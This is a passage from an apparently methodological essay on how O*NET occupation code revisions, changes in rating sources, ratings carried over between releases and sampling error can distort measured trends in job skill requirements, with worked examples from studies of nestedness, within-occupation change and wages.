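where the sum runs over all occupations. The average occupation has 35 links, and one with exactly 35 adds 595 to the total. If the 2005 table had 941 occupations (the number matched in that year's data) and the 2019 table had 968, then *N*c per occupation went from 610 to 673. That is a rise of 10%, compared with 13% for the raw total, so the longer list accounts for about a quarter of the increase.

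The remaining increase may not involve nesting either. The formula depends only on how many skills each occupation needs, so an occupation that needs Programming and Mathematics adds as much as one that needs Programming and Repairing. An increase from about 33 to 35 links per occupation would be enough to produce the whole 10%.

Such an increase in density would also affect NODF. *Measuring Nestedness* (Payrató-Borràs, Hernández and Moreno, 2020) found that denser networks have higher NODF in tests on 199 ecological and economic networks. In a table filled at random, NODF roughly equals the percentage filled (ignoring ties). Going from 33 to 35 links out of 120 would therefore add about 1.5 points in a random table, compared with the reported rise of 2.7 points. This is only a rough guide because the real table is far from random, but density could plausibly explain half of the change.

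The temperature result is harder to attribute to density. According to Payrató-Borràs and colleagues, denser networks tend to look less nested on this measure, so an increase in density should have worked against the reported result. Larger networks look more nested, but the 2019 list is only 3% longer. Payrató-Borràs and colleagues also found that temperature is systematically biased when compared with randomized networks, and they recommend using it with care, if at all. Still, it is probably the best of the four pieces of evidence that something besides density changed.

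The checkerboard score is an average, so it depends on the mix of occupations and does not automatically change when the list gets longer. Ecologists designed it to detect species that exclude each other. *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* (2020) explains that a checkerboard is a pair of species and a pair of islands where each species lives on only one of the islands. Here, occupations take the place of species, and skills take the place of islands. Two occupations with very different skills form many checkerboards and two similar ones form few, so adding occupations that resemble existing ones lowers the score.

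A simple model gives a sense of how much. Suppose every occupation is either professional or manual, and only pairs from different groups add to the score. If a share *p* of occupations is professional, the score is proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*). Start with 941 occupations, 60% of them professional. Then suppose that by 2019 there are 968, including 152 new professional ones, the number of new and emerging occupations that O*NET reports for its 2010 list. To reach that total, 125 of the old ones must have disappeared, mainly through mergers:

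| Where the 125 lost occupations came from | Professional share in 2019 | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups, in proportion | 66% | 7% |
| Only the manual group | 74% | 20% |

The reported fall was 19%. The changed mix of occupations could account for all of it only in the extreme case. Real pairs within each group also add to the score, which would make both effects smaller. The mix seems likely to explain only part of the fall.

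The published article, *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, repeats the same four pairs of numbers. Neither its main text nor its methods section reports a recalculation using only occupations that match one to one. The article uses randomized data to judge how much each skill contributes to nesting, but it compares the two years using the raw measures. Skills may well have become more nested, but the size of the increase is uncertain until someone repeats the calculation on the same occupations in both years and compares each year with its own randomized tables.

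### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a balanced panel, which keeps only occupations observed in both years. This sets ℓ and *e* to zero, leaving only the change among continuing occupations. However, it also excludes new occupations. If technology changes work mainly by creating occupations such as penetration tester, a balanced panel will show little change even if the real effect is large.

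A balanced panel also has to follow the same jobs, not just the same codes. In the nursing example, keeping only the code for registered nurses would show a false fall. Adding back the other three occupations and weighting by employment would correctly show no change.

Fixed occupation groups avoid this problem and can reach very high coverage, such as 302 of 306 groups in Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon's panel, but they hide differences between the occupations they combine. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) measured these differences for exposure scores, which estimate how far AI could perform an occupation's tasks. The study uses 451 harmonized census codes, some of which combine several newer codes. Within the combined codes, the increase in exposure as AI improves typically differs by 4.7 points between the most and least affected occupation, and in a tenth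 of them by more than 15.7 points. The standard deviation across all occupations is about 12 points, so a few dozen codes hide differences as large as those the study is meant to explain. The study therefore repeats its main estimates using only the one-to-one codes, an easy check that more studies could do.

Another option is to hold the ratings fixed. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) combines a panel of 306 occupations with skill requirements from a single O*NET release, 28.2. This removes both false and real changes in ratings, so the skills required in an average job can change only because people move between occupations.

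Weighting by employment keeps new occupations in the data and counts each in proportion to its size. This is usually the best choice for statements about workers. But O*NET's subdivisions have no employment counts, and the weighted average depends heavily on a few large occupations. If one occupation has 5% of employment and a new survey moves its rating by half a point, the overall average moves by 0.025, more than the 100 new occupations moved it in the earlier example. Weighting is also less suitable for questions about occupations themselves, such as whether they are becoming more alike.

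Researchers can also reweight the average so that each major group has the same share in both years. Suppose computer occupations are 10% of the earlier list and 15% of the later one. Their average level of Programming is 4.0 in both years, and the average for all other occupations is 0.5. The unweighted average rises from 0.85 to about 1.03, but with the earlier shares it stays at 0.85. Reweighting would help correct for the uneven additions between 2005 and 2019.

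Reweighting by group does not correct for changes in the mix of occupations within a group. If the new computer occupations require more Programming than the old ones did, the group's average will still rise. Holding the shares constant also removes any real growth in computer work from the trend. For a study of the workforce, it makes more sense to weight each group by its actual share of employment in each year and report separately how much of the change comes from shifts in those shares.

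When none of these is convincing, a study can report bounds. Let *u* be the share of workers in unmatched occupations, and *D* the unknown change in their ratings. The change for all workers is

Δ = (1 − *u*)(*C*₁ − *C*₀) + *uD*

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' comparison, 12.6% of employment was outside the one-to-one matches. With that value for *u*, and a rise of 0.10 among the matched occupations, the result depends on what *D* could be:

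| Assumption about unmatched occupations | Range for the change among all workers |
|---|---|
| Anything the 0-to-7 level scale allows | −0.79 to 0.97 |
| A change of at most 0.5 in either direction | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| The same change as in matched occupations | 0.10 |

The widest bounds are useless here, as they often are. The middle row is more informative, but only if readers accept the limit of 0.5. Reporting the value of *D* that would reverse the conclusion may be clearer. In this example, ratings in the unmatched occupations would have to fall by about 0.7 on average before the overall change became negative. Readers can then judge whether a fall that large is plausible.

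### Comparing the releases on either side of a revision

Researchers can also directly measure the effect of recoding by comparing the releases just before and just after O*NET adopts a new occupation list. If O*NET collected no new ratings in between, any difference comes from the codes. Releases 25.0 and 25.1 are the best example, because O*NET moved its existing ratings from the 2010 list to the 2019 list.

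Of the 874 occupations with skill ratings in release 25.1, 821 kept their existing data and 53 had transitional ratings. If release 25.0 still had ratings for about 968 occupations, as release 24.1 did, then about 147 of them did not continue as a rated occupation of their own. For the 821, the ratings should be identical in both releases, so the first term of the decomposition is zero. That leaves

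*M*₁ − *M*₀ ≈ 0.06(*E*₁ − *C*₁) − 0.15(*L*₀ − *C*₀)

If the entering and leaving occupations both had ratings 0.3 points above those of the continuing occupations, the average would fall by about 0.03 as soon as the codes changed. Researchers can calculate the actual figure for each skill from the two files. If a study spans the revision and finds a change no larger than that figure, the result gives little reason to think that work has changed.

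The check works for skills, abilities, knowledge, work activities and work context, but not for everything in the database. According to O*NET's release notes, release 25.1 changed the code, title or description of 345 occupations. It also added or revised task statements for 127 occupations, technology skills and tools for 98, and alternate job titles for 497. A comparison of tasks or technologies across the two releases would therefore mix recoding with new information. The 53 aggregated occupations have no education ratings, so they drop out of any comparison of required education.

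The choice of starting release also affects the measured change. Release 25.0 contained new ratings for 100 occupations, so a comparison of 24.3 with 25.1 would include the effect of those ratings.

Comparing releases 15.0 and 15.1 provides a similar check on the switch to the 2010 list. The only new occupations with ratings were the six aggregated ones, less than 1% of the total. Another 50 occupations with existing data kept the same ratings and changed only their codes, so a researcher who joined the two releases on the raw code would lose all 50.

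The two earlier revisions are less convenient because O*NET released new data at the same time. Release 10.0, the first with the 2006 list, had new ratings for 100 occupations. Release 14.0, the first with the 2009 list, had new ratings of abilities, knowledge, work activities and work context for 117. Its notes list no new skill ratings. The files give the date of each rating, so a researcher can exclude the ratings that were new in each release and compare the rest.

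Comparing adjacent releases shows only the immediate effect of a revision, because inherited ratings change only when O*NET next collects data on those occupations. New occupations may also have to wait for their first ratings. Release 26.0 updated ratings for 100 occupations and release 27.0 for 80, so the effects of the 2019 list were probably still entering the data nearly two years after the switch.

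The same approach could help settle the question about nestedness. The comparison by Hosseinioun and colleagues runs from release 9.0 to release 24.1, so it spans the revisions of 2006, 2009 and 2010. Calculating the four measures just before and just after each revision would show how much they jump when the list of occupations changes. Calculating them within each period, using only occupations present throughout it, would show whether nesting also increased while the codes stayed the same.

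## Rating changes caused by data collection

Even if a crosswalk linked every job in 2005 to the right occupation in 2019, O*NET's ratings could show false changes, because O*NET replaced many of the people and methods used to produce them between those years. The ratings could also hide real changes, because each release updates only some occupations and repeats the old ratings for the rest.

### From analysts' ratings to surveys

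For the earliest O*NET releases, from 1998 through 4.0 (June 2002), occupational analysts produced the ratings by refining existing data from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and extrapolating from them to O*NET's descriptors, rather than by using surveys. The O*NET program calls these releases transitional and "strongly" encourages researchers who study change over time to start with release 5.0 (April 2003).

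Release 5.0 was the first with data from the new collection program, which relied mainly on surveys of job holders. It also added fields for each rating's date and source. But it isn't a clean baseline, because it mixes old and new ratings. According to O*NET's *Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, only 54 of more than 900 occupations had new ratings, so about 94% still had the old ones.

The schedule in O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* shows how slowly the new ratings came in:

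| Release | Date | Occupations with new ratings | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | April 2003 | 54 | 54 |
| 6.0 | July 2004 | 126 | 180 |
| 7.0 | December 2004 | 100 | 280 |
| 8.0 | June 2005 | 100 | 380 |
| 9.0 | December 2005 | 100 | 480 |

Hosseinioun and colleagues matched 941 occupations in their 2005 data. If O*NET had not yet renewed any occupation twice, 561 (60%) still had the old analysts' ratings in release 8.0, and 461 (49%) had them in release 9.0. O*NET did not finish replacing these ratings until release 13.0, in June 2008.

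The source of the ratings therefore differs between release 9.0 and a release from 2019 for about half of all occupations. The effect may be systematic. The 1993 panel that recommended replacing the dictionary thought the dictionary often emphasized manual requirements over cognitive ones. If the analysts' ratings inherited that emphasis, replacing those ratings would make cognitive skills seem to rise and manual skills seem to fall.

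Hosseinioun and colleagues found roughly this pattern between 2005 and 2019. Work may really have changed in this way, but the result could also come partly from retiring the dictionary's data.

### Who rates skills, abilities and knowledge

After the switch to surveys, job holders rated skills for a few years. Analysts then took over again, using a new procedure. *O\*NET Analyst Occupational Skills Ratings* (Tsacoumis and Willison, 2010) describes this procedure, which follows the one analysts already used for abilities.

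The second switch is easy to find in the release notes. Release 15.0, from July 2010, had new ratings of knowledge, work activities and work context for 120 occupations, but new skill ratings for 853. The groups of descriptors therefore have different histories:

| Descriptors | Through release 4.0 | New ratings in releases 5.0 to 14.0 | New ratings from release 15.0 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, work activities, work context | Analysts, from dictionary data | Mainly job holders | Job holders and occupational experts |
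| Skills | Analysts, from dictionary data | Mainly job holders | Analysts, with a new procedure |
| Abilities | Analysts, from dictionary data | Analysts, with a new procedure | Analysts, with much the same procedure |

In a study that compares skills before and after release 15.0, the source or method of the ratings changes for every occupation, including those that O*NET had already surveyed. If job holders tend to rate their own jobs higher than analysts do, skill requirements would seem to fall in 2010. The National Research Council considers it an open question whether job holders or analysts are more accurate, so there is no standard correction.

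The study by Hosseinioun and colleagues uses 120 descriptors, including 35 skills, all of which changed source or method between 2005 and 2019. The other 85 descriptors, which are abilities and areas of knowledge, had broadly the same kind of source at both dates, but only in the roughly 480 occupations that O*NET had renewed by release 9.0. At most about 36% of the ratings are therefore comparable by source (85/120 × 480/941). The knowledge ratings for those 480 occupations would be a good way to check whether the trend holds.

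For skills, release 15.0 is a better starting point than 5.0 because its ratings for nearly every rated occupation come from analysts, the current type of source, as do later ratings. A study of knowledge or work activities can start earlier if it uses each occupation's first survey rating, whichever release that appeared in.

The analysts' method changed somewhat even after 2010. Fleisher and Tsacoumis (2012), in *O*NET Analyst Occupational Skills Ratings*, explain that analysts who rate an occupation for a second time now take its previous ratings into account. A companion report, *O*NET Analyst Occupational Abilities Ratings*, describes the same change for abilities.

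Analysts seem to rely on those earlier numbers. O*NET flags a skill's level when the eight analysts disagree too much, and the December 2024 edition of *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills* gives the share of ratings flagged in each round:

| Round of ratings | Occupations rated | New occupations with no earlier ratings | Levels flagged for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100 | – | 0.00% |
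| 23 | 80 | 32 | 0.86% |
| 24 | 90 | – | 0.00% |
| 25 | 101 | 21 | 0.96% |

(The dashes mark rounds for which the report gives no count of new occupations.)

Analysts disagreed more in the two rounds with many new occupations, and the report suggests this is because those occupations had no earlier ratings. Showing analysts the old ratings reduces random noise, but it probably also keeps new ratings close to old ones, so an unchanged skill rating is weak evidence that the work stayed the same.

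### Ratings carried over from earlier releases

Since 2009, O*NET has updated the ratings for about 100 occupations a year, using surveys of job holders and experts. At that pace, updating all of the roughly 900 rated occupations takes about nine years, but some wait much longer. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, found that release 29.1, which came out after August 2024, still contained ratings from 2006. They also warn that O*NET's surveys were not meant for longitudinal research.

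Carried-over ratings make a trend appear later and smaller than it is. Suppose O*NET rates 900 occupations and renews the ratings of 100 of them each year, accurately and in a fixed rotation. Suppose also that the level of some skill, until then constant, starts to rise by 0.10 points a year in every occupation. After three years, the three renewed groups show rises of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 points, and the other six show none. The average measured rise across all nine groups is 0.07 points, while the true rise is 0.30.

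| Years since the rise began | True rise | Rise in the database | Share of the true rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 22% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 39% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 56% |
| 12 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 67% |

After nine years, when every occupation has a new rating, the database average rises as fast as the real requirement but stays 0.40 points below it. A sudden change would look gradual for the same reason. If the requirement jumped by 0.90 points in one year, the database average would rise by 0.10 points a year for nine years.

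At least 484 (53%) of the 910 occupations with skill ratings in August 2026 had received no new ones since release 27.0, in August 2022, which seriously limits studies of recent change. O*NET published new skill ratings for 90 occupations in release 28.0, 101 in 29.0, 78 in 30.0 and 157 in 31.0, its newest release. These are at most 426 different occupations, since some may appear twice. Counting occupations without new ratings as unchanged would roughly halve the average change.

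The ratings for a single occupation can also date from different times. According to O*NET, release 31.0 had new skills and abilities data for 157 occupations, new knowledge data for 168, and new work activities and work context data for 177. A recent date on an occupation's knowledge ratings therefore doesn't mean that its skill ratings are just as recent.

### Does a difference of 0.3 exceed the noise?

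A new rating from the same kind of source still contains sampling error. O*NET aims for 20 job holders per questionnaire and accepts an occupation once it has at least 15 usable responses. Meisenbacher and colleagues report an average of 71 observations per occupation, but each job holder completes only one of three main questionnaires, so most individual ratings are probably based on far fewer answers.

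O*NET has published the typical precision of these ratings, based on 143 occupations. With 15 to 25 respondents, the median 95% confidence interval extends 0.6 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. For one rating in ten, the interval extends at least 1.0 points either side on the five-point scale and at least 1.6 on the seven-point scale.

To test a change, the researcher needs the standard error of the difference between the two ratings. If the ratings are independent and have standard errors *s*₀ and *s*₁, it is

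*s*_d = √(*s*₀² + *s*₁²)

A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, *s*_d. For a typical importance rating from job holders, the standard error is 0.6 / 1.96, or 0.31. With the same precision at both dates, *s*_d is 0.43. A difference of 0.3 is 0.7 times *s*_d, so it could easily be noise.

The analysts' skill ratings are more precise, with a median standard error of 0.16 for both importance and level, but not precise enough:

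| Type of rating | Typical standard error | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference | 0.3 divided by the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, from job holders | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Level, from job holders | 0.46 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.5 |
| Importance or level of skills, from analysts | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 1.3 |

A change of 0.3 in one occupation is not significant in any of the three cases. In the last row, the formula may overstate the noise in the difference, because analysts who see the old ratings do not produce independent new ones. Their standard errors also measure only how much eight people disagree after reading the same material, so they would miss any error about what workers do that all eight share.

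Averages across occupations are much more precise. If 100 occupations have new importance ratings from job holders and their errors are independent, the standard error of the average difference is 0.43 / √100, or 0.04. An average rise of 0.3 would be far too large to be sampling noise. But it could still come from a change of source, because averaging over more occupations does not reduce an error that pushes all their ratings in the same direction.

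Testing many ratings also produces false positives. Comparing 33 areas of knowledge across 900 occupations takes 29,700 tests, and about 1,500 of them would be significant at the 5% level even if nothing had changed. Unless the study corrects for the number of tests, a list of the occupations with the largest changes will therefore include many whose ratings differ only by chance.

O*NET first published standard errors in release 5.1, in November 2003, but later discovered that its original method made them much too large. It switched methods and republished the affected estimates. For a rating from those first years, it is safer to use the standard error from a later release that still includes the same rating. Releases before 28.2 also rounded standard errors to two decimal places, so a very small one could appear as zero, and a study that weights ratings by their precision would then divide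 by zero.

### Changes in who answers the surveys

Standard errors don't capture changes in which people respond. From 2001 to 2022, 68% of eligible workplaces and 63% of the selected employees took part. In 2020 to 2022, the rates were 39% and 48%. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined response of about 43% for the whole period and 19% for the last three years. O*NET adjusts its weights for nonresponse using characteristics such as industry, region and workplace size, but this can't remove every difference between people who respond and people who don't.

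As response rates fell, O*NET made more use of occupational experts, who can be trainers or supervisors as well as job holders (O*NET, 2024). It finds them through sources such as professional associations and reports their answers without weights, since they are not a random sample of the occupation. By the end of 2022, it had finished collecting data from experts for 553 occupations. If an occupation's first knowledge ratings came from employees and its next ones from experts, part of any difference may come from the change in respondents.

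O*NET once required its sample for each occupation to cover industries that employ at least 80% of the occupation's workers, and later lowered the minimum to 50%. To test the effect, O*NET took 18 occupations with the higher coverage and recalculated selected results using only enough industries to cover half of the workers. The differences were small and went in both directions, so the lower minimum is unlikely to have created a trend in the ratings.

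### Scale and method changes from 2021 to 2026

The meaning of a level rating also depends on its anchors, the examples that show raters what points on the scale mean. For the skill Systems Evaluation, the National Research Council lists "understanding why a client is unhappy with a product" as the anchor for level 4 and evaluating a computer system's performance for level 6. A rater shown different anchors might choose a different number for the same job.

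O*NET revised 89 anchors for skills and abilities in release 26.0 and 60 for knowledge and work activities in release 26.1, according to its *Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. It made a larger change in October 2024, when it introduced new anchors for knowledge and work activities, which now mark only low, moderate and high points on the scale.

The database's own list of anchors adopted the low, moderate and high format only in release 30.2, in February 2026. Many ratings now in the database still come from people who saw the old examples. A researcher can find what a level of 4 meant to someone in 2015 by checking the anchors in a release from that time. Importance ratings don't use these anchors, so they are safer for comparing data from before and after October 2024.

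Other recent changes can produce false results in particular files:

| Release | What O*NET changed | What a careless comparison could show |
|---|---|---|
| 29.0, August 2024 | Raised the share of respondents who must find a task relevant from 10% to 25% | Occupations losing tasks |
| 30.1, December 2025 | Revised the list of work styles and rated 891 occupations with a combined AI and expert method | Changes in work styles almost everywhere at once |
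| 30.2, February 2026 | Updated vocational interests for 871 occupations with a combined machine-learning and expert method | Occupations suddenly suiting people with different interests |
| 30.3, May 2026 | Divided and renamed files, and dropped the files on tools and work values | Missing skills or whole groups of descriptors |

The new rule for tasks affected the 80 occupations with new task ratings in release 29.0, and also 466 task statements in 228 other occupations. If 15% of the people in an occupation did a task in both 2020 and 2024, the old rule would keep the task and the new rule, with its 25% cutoff, would remove it, although the share had not changed. A study that counts tasks should apply the 25% cutoff to the older release as well.

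Work styles are personal characteristics that affect how well someone does a job. Until release 30.0, their ratings came from the same surveys as the knowledge ratings. The ratings in release 30.1 come from a different method and a revised list of work styles, so they should start a new series. Because they have new dates and cover nearly every occupation, they could look like an unusually complete update of the old series.

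The split of the skills file is easier to handle. In the current O*NET database, "Essential Skills" has 18,200 rows and "Transferable Skills" has 45,500. Each file covers 910 occupations on two scales, so the first contains 10 skills and the second contains 25. Appending one file to the other restores the usual 35 skills. O*NET also provides a migration document that matches old file and column names to new ones.

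In September 2026, O*NET published a plan to expand its work context descriptors from 57 to 81, adding subjects such as remote work and electronic monitoring. The plan also recommends new definitions and measurement methods, and is meant to support AI-assisted data collection later. Earlier releases will have no ratings for the new descriptors, but this won't be evidence that remote work was absent in those years.

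### Keeping only renewed ratings

O*NET gives researchers some help in identifying which ratings it has actually updated. In its release archive in November 2021, it referred longitudinal researchers to a spreadsheet called "O*NET Longitudinal Data Updates." It also lists the occupations it has updated more than once with data from job holders or experts. By August 2025, that list included 776 of the 895 occupations with such data, or 87%.

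The date and source fields allow a more exact check, because they apply to individual ratings. After linking the occupation codes, a researcher can do the following:

1. Pair the two ratings for each occupation, descriptor and scale.
2. Drop the pair if the later release has the same date as the earlier one, since the rating is a copy.
3. Drop the pair if the sources differ, including any rating that release 25.1 aggregated from older occupations.
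4. For skills and abilities, check the dates as well as the source, because both the old dictionary-based ratings and the current ones came from analysts.
5. For levels of knowledge and work activities, keep ratings from before and after October 2024 apart.

Researchers need to check dates to identify newly collected ratings, because a new rating can equal the old one. Dropping all unchanged ratings would exclude these cases, which are real evidence of stability. A new occupation code doesn't show that the ratings are new either, since an occupation can get a new code and keep its old ratings.

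These invented importance ratings for one area of knowledge show how much the filter can matter:

| Occupation | Earlier rating | Later rating | Apparent change | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2, job holders, 2004 | 3.2, job holders, 2004 | 0.0 | No, it is a copy |
| B | 2.8, analysts, 2002 | 3.4, job holders, 2012 | 0.6 | No, the source changed |
| C | 3.1, job holders, 2005 | 3.3, job holders, 2016 | 0.2 | Yes |
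| D | 3.0, job holders, 2006 | 3.5, experts, 2017 | 0.5 | No, the source changed |

The average change across all four occupations is 0.33. Occupation C, the only one with two separate ratings from the same kind of source, rose by 0.2. Dropping only the copied rating would raise the average to 0.43, which is even further from Occupation C's change.

A strict filter can remove much of the data, and the remaining occupations may not be typical. For instance, experts more often rate small or new occupations, so excluding every pair of ratings that switches from job holders to experts would disproportionately remove those occupations. One compromise is to group these pairs separately and check whether their average change differs from that of pairs with a constant source. If it does, the study should not pool the two groups.

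The dates also give the time between ratings. Occupation C's two ratings are 11 years apart, so its rise of 0.2 is about 0.02 a year. Another occupation in the same two releases might have ratings from 2004 and 2018, or from 2005 and 2008. Dividing each change by its own interval makes the changes comparable, but the yearly figure is less precise when the interval is short. With a standard error of 0.43 for the difference, the yearly change has a standard error of 0.04 points over 11 years and 0.14 over three.

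## What studies of changing work found and how they handled the codes

Most studies that follow occupations over time find that work changes more within occupations than through shifts of employment between them. If so, forecasts that hold each occupation's content fixed and project only its employment miss most of the change. But mishandling the codes can produce the same finding. If researchers overlook that a code was split, the old occupation will seem to have changed from within, and if they drop new occupations, they will miss some of the movement of employment between occupations.

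*Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020) is the most direct test. *Skill biased technical change* (Ross, 2015) earlier used a panel built from archived O*NET releases to study wages. *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics* (Consoli, Marin and colleagues, 2022) went back to 1980 by joining O*NET to the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. *The Distribution of Occupational Tasks in the United States* (Cole, Cowell and colleagues, 2022) linked an O*NET panel to census survey records to compare workers by age, race and gender.

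| Study | Ratings compared | Occupations kept | Link between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues | O*NET files from 2008 and 2018 | 371 | SOC codes, with no stated crosswalk between SOC versions |
| Ross | 17 O*NET releases, 2003 to 2013 | Broad occupations and minor groups | Averages within these larger SOC groups |
| Consoli and colleagues | Dictionary of 1977 and 1991, O*NET 4.0 and 18.0 | 322 | A fixed list based on 1990 census codes |
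| Cole and colleagues | O*NET panel, 2005 to 2019 | Those present in both 2005 and 2019 | A crosswalk between SOC and O*NET-SOC codes |

### Job holders' answers, 2005 to 2015

Freeman and colleagues used only ratings from job holders, so O*NET's switch from analysts to surveys does not affect their results. They took 170 job characteristics from four questionnaires, on work context, education and training, work activities, and knowledge. The last two questionnaires ask for both importance and level ratings, which brings the total to 244 items. The earlier answers date from 2003 to 2008 and the later ones from 2013 to 2018. Since the periods don't overlap, no later rating can be a copy of an earlier one. An occupation's two ratings could be five to 15 years apart, so the researchers used straight-line estimates to adjust them to 2005 and 2015.

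These requirements excluded a large part of the workforce. O*NET covered 87.3% of employment in 2005 and 85.5% in 2015, but the 371 occupations in the study covered only 57.7% and 60.4%.

For each item, the researchers weighted occupations by employment and split the change in the average into three sums. If *w*ᵢ₀ and *r*ᵢ₀ are occupation *i*'s share of workers and its rating in 2005, and Δ is the change by 2015, then

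Δ*R* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ₀Δ*r*ᵢ + Σᵢ *r*ᵢ₀Δ*w*ᵢ + Σᵢ Δ*w*ᵢΔ*r*ᵢ

The first sum is the change within occupations, or what would have happened if the ratings had changed but every occupation had kept its share of workers. The second is the change between occupations, with the ratings held at their 2005 values. The third is an interaction, which is positive if the occupations whose ratings rose also tended to gain workers.

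For example, the average importance of knowledge of computers and electronics went from 2.526 to 2.767 on the five-point scale:

0.241 = 0.235 − 0.012 + 0.018

Change within occupations accounts for 98% of the rise. Employment shifted slightly toward occupations that had needed less computer knowledge in 2005, which reduced the total by 0.012. The interaction added 0.018, because occupations where computer knowledge became more important tended to grow. The choice of formula makes little difference for this item. A formula that uses averages of the two years splits the interaction equally between the other two parts, and would give 0.244 within occupations and −0.003 between them.

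The within part was larger than the between part for all 17 items the paper reports in detail, and for 222 of all 244 items (91%). Most changes were modest, and some went against common expectations. The share of workers who described their job as highly or completely automated fell from 17.4% to 14.3%, and the share reporting a lot of freedom to make decisions fell from 71.5% to 66.8%. The share for whom working in a group or team was important rose from 74.2% to 79.8%.

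The between-occupation part is small partly because employment did not shift much between occupations. The researchers report an index of dissimilarity of 0.0775, so growing occupations gained about 7.75 percentage points of employment from shrinking ones. Even if the growing occupations had averaged a full point higher on some item than the shrinking ones, the between-occupation part would have been only about 0.08. Growth was also only weakly related to the ratings. An occupation's degree of automation in 2005 explains less than 1% of the variation in how its employment share changed.

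### Could the method favor change within occupations?

The 2008 files use O*NET's 2006 occupation list and the 2018 files use its 2010 list, so the comparison spans two revisions, including the switch to the 2010 SOC. The employment data also changed SOC versions. Freeman and colleagues write that the two sources "merge easily but not completely" and do not describe a crosswalk between versions.

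If Freeman and colleagues joined the files on raw six-digit codes, they lost registered nurses, who make up about 2% of employment and got a new code in 2010. They would also have kept public relations specialists and counted any effect of that occupation's narrower definition as change within the occupation. They have put their data and program in a public archive, so it would be easy to check how they joined the files.

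Leaving out new occupations also removes movement between occupations. The 371 occupations grew from 57.7% to 60.4% of employment, so the rest of the workforce shrank by 2.7 points relative to them, and the decomposition does not count that shift. If the excluded occupations averaged half a point lower on some item, the shift would add about 0.014 to the between part. That is more than the between part for any of the four areas of knowledge in the paper's table, but it is tiny compared with the 0.235 for computers. (An earlier draft by Freeman and colleagues put the 2005 coverage at 61.5%, with the same table of results. On that figure, the 371 occupations' share fell slightly.)

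Work within the excluded occupations may also have changed faster than work within the others, in which case leaving them out understates within-occupation change. It is therefore hard to tell whether the exclusion raises or lowers the main result overall.

Noise in the ratings is a bigger concern for the count of 222. The within part adds up changes in ratings, so it contains sampling error from both surveys. The between part multiplies the 2005 ratings by small changes in employment, which shrinks the error. The change in one importance rating has a standard error of 0.43, so the average change over 371 equally weighted occupations has a standard error of 0.43 / √371, or 0.022. It would probably be larger with real employment weights, because a few big occupations dominate the average.

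Noise alone would therefore often produce a within part of about 0.02. The between parts for the four areas of knowledge range from 0.001 to 0.012 in absolute value, so the within part could easily exceed them even if no occupation had changed. The straight-line adjustment can increase the noise. For an occupation with ratings from 2008 and 2013, extending the line to 2005 and 2015 doubles the measured change and any error in it.

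A change in how people answer would also be counted in the within part. If later respondents rated every importance item 0.05 points higher than earlier ones would have, the within part would rise by 0.05 for each item and the between part would not change. A uniform shift like this can't explain the main results, though, because the importance of computer knowledge rose by 0.241 while that of mathematics fell by 0.047.

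The researchers made several checks. They used level ratings as well as importance ratings, and they repeated the work context results with mean answers instead of the share of workers choosing one of the top two answers. They consider the two sets of results very similar, but the online appendix by Freeman and colleagues shows that two of the items most relevant to technology are much closer to a tie when they use means:

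| Item | Within, top two answers | Between, top two answers | Within, mean answer | Between, mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | −0.029 | −0.006 | −0.027 | −0.024 |
| Pace determined by equipment | −0.015 | −0.011 | −0.046 | −0.043 |
| Time making repetitive motions | 0.013 | −0.006 | 0.036 | −0.018 |
| Public speaking | 0.041 | −0.001 | 0.132 | 0.001 |
| Work with group or team | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.016 |

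For degree of automation, the within part is about five times the between part in one version and barely larger in the other. Unstructured work falls slightly when measured by the share of top answers but rises slightly when measured by the mean. The results for public speaking and teamwork differ much less between the two versions.

Freeman and colleagues also cite a study by Martina Bisello and colleagues, which used European Working Conditions Survey data for 15 countries from 1995 to 2015. For seven of eight attributes, change within occupations was larger than change between them. The agreement is useful because the survey doesn't use O*NET's codes or respondents, although noise in occupation averages could inflate the within-occupation part in both sources.

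There is strong evidence that computer knowledge, public speaking and teamwork became more important within occupations. The 91% figure is less reliable because it counts tiny and large changes equally.

### Do wages respond when an occupation's tasks change?

Ross (2015) asked whether people earn more or less when the tasks in their occupation change. Ross linked O*NET releases from November 2003 to July 2013 to the Survey of Income and Program Participation, which interviews the same people repeatedly. The sample has 94,636 people aged 25 to 55. Ross combined O*NET items into indexes of abstract tasks (such as analyzing data), routine tasks, and non-routine manual tasks.

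The estimated effect on wages shrank as Ross added controls. These figures are for broad SOC occupations, and each is the difference in hourly wages, in standard deviations, that goes with an index one standard deviation higher:

| What the estimate compares | Abstract tasks | Routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Different people with similar education, age and other characteristics | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| The same person at different times | 0.09 | −0.01 |
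| The same person at different times, after removing each occupation's usual pay | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The estimate in the last row uses only changes in an occupation's own ratings, and these had no detectable effect. Ross concluded that the apparent wage effects came from people changing occupations. He suggested that employers may be slow to adjust wages, so that new technology moves people to other jobs instead.

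The way Ross built the panel could also push the estimate toward zero. Copied ratings and the switch from analysts to job holders both make the measured changes a poor guide to real ones. Random error in a measured change shrinks its estimated effect by a factor of

σ²(true change) / [σ²(true change) + σ²(error)]

If true changes in a rating had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the error had a standard deviation of 0.43, this factor would be 0.33, and the estimated wage effect would be about a third of its true size.

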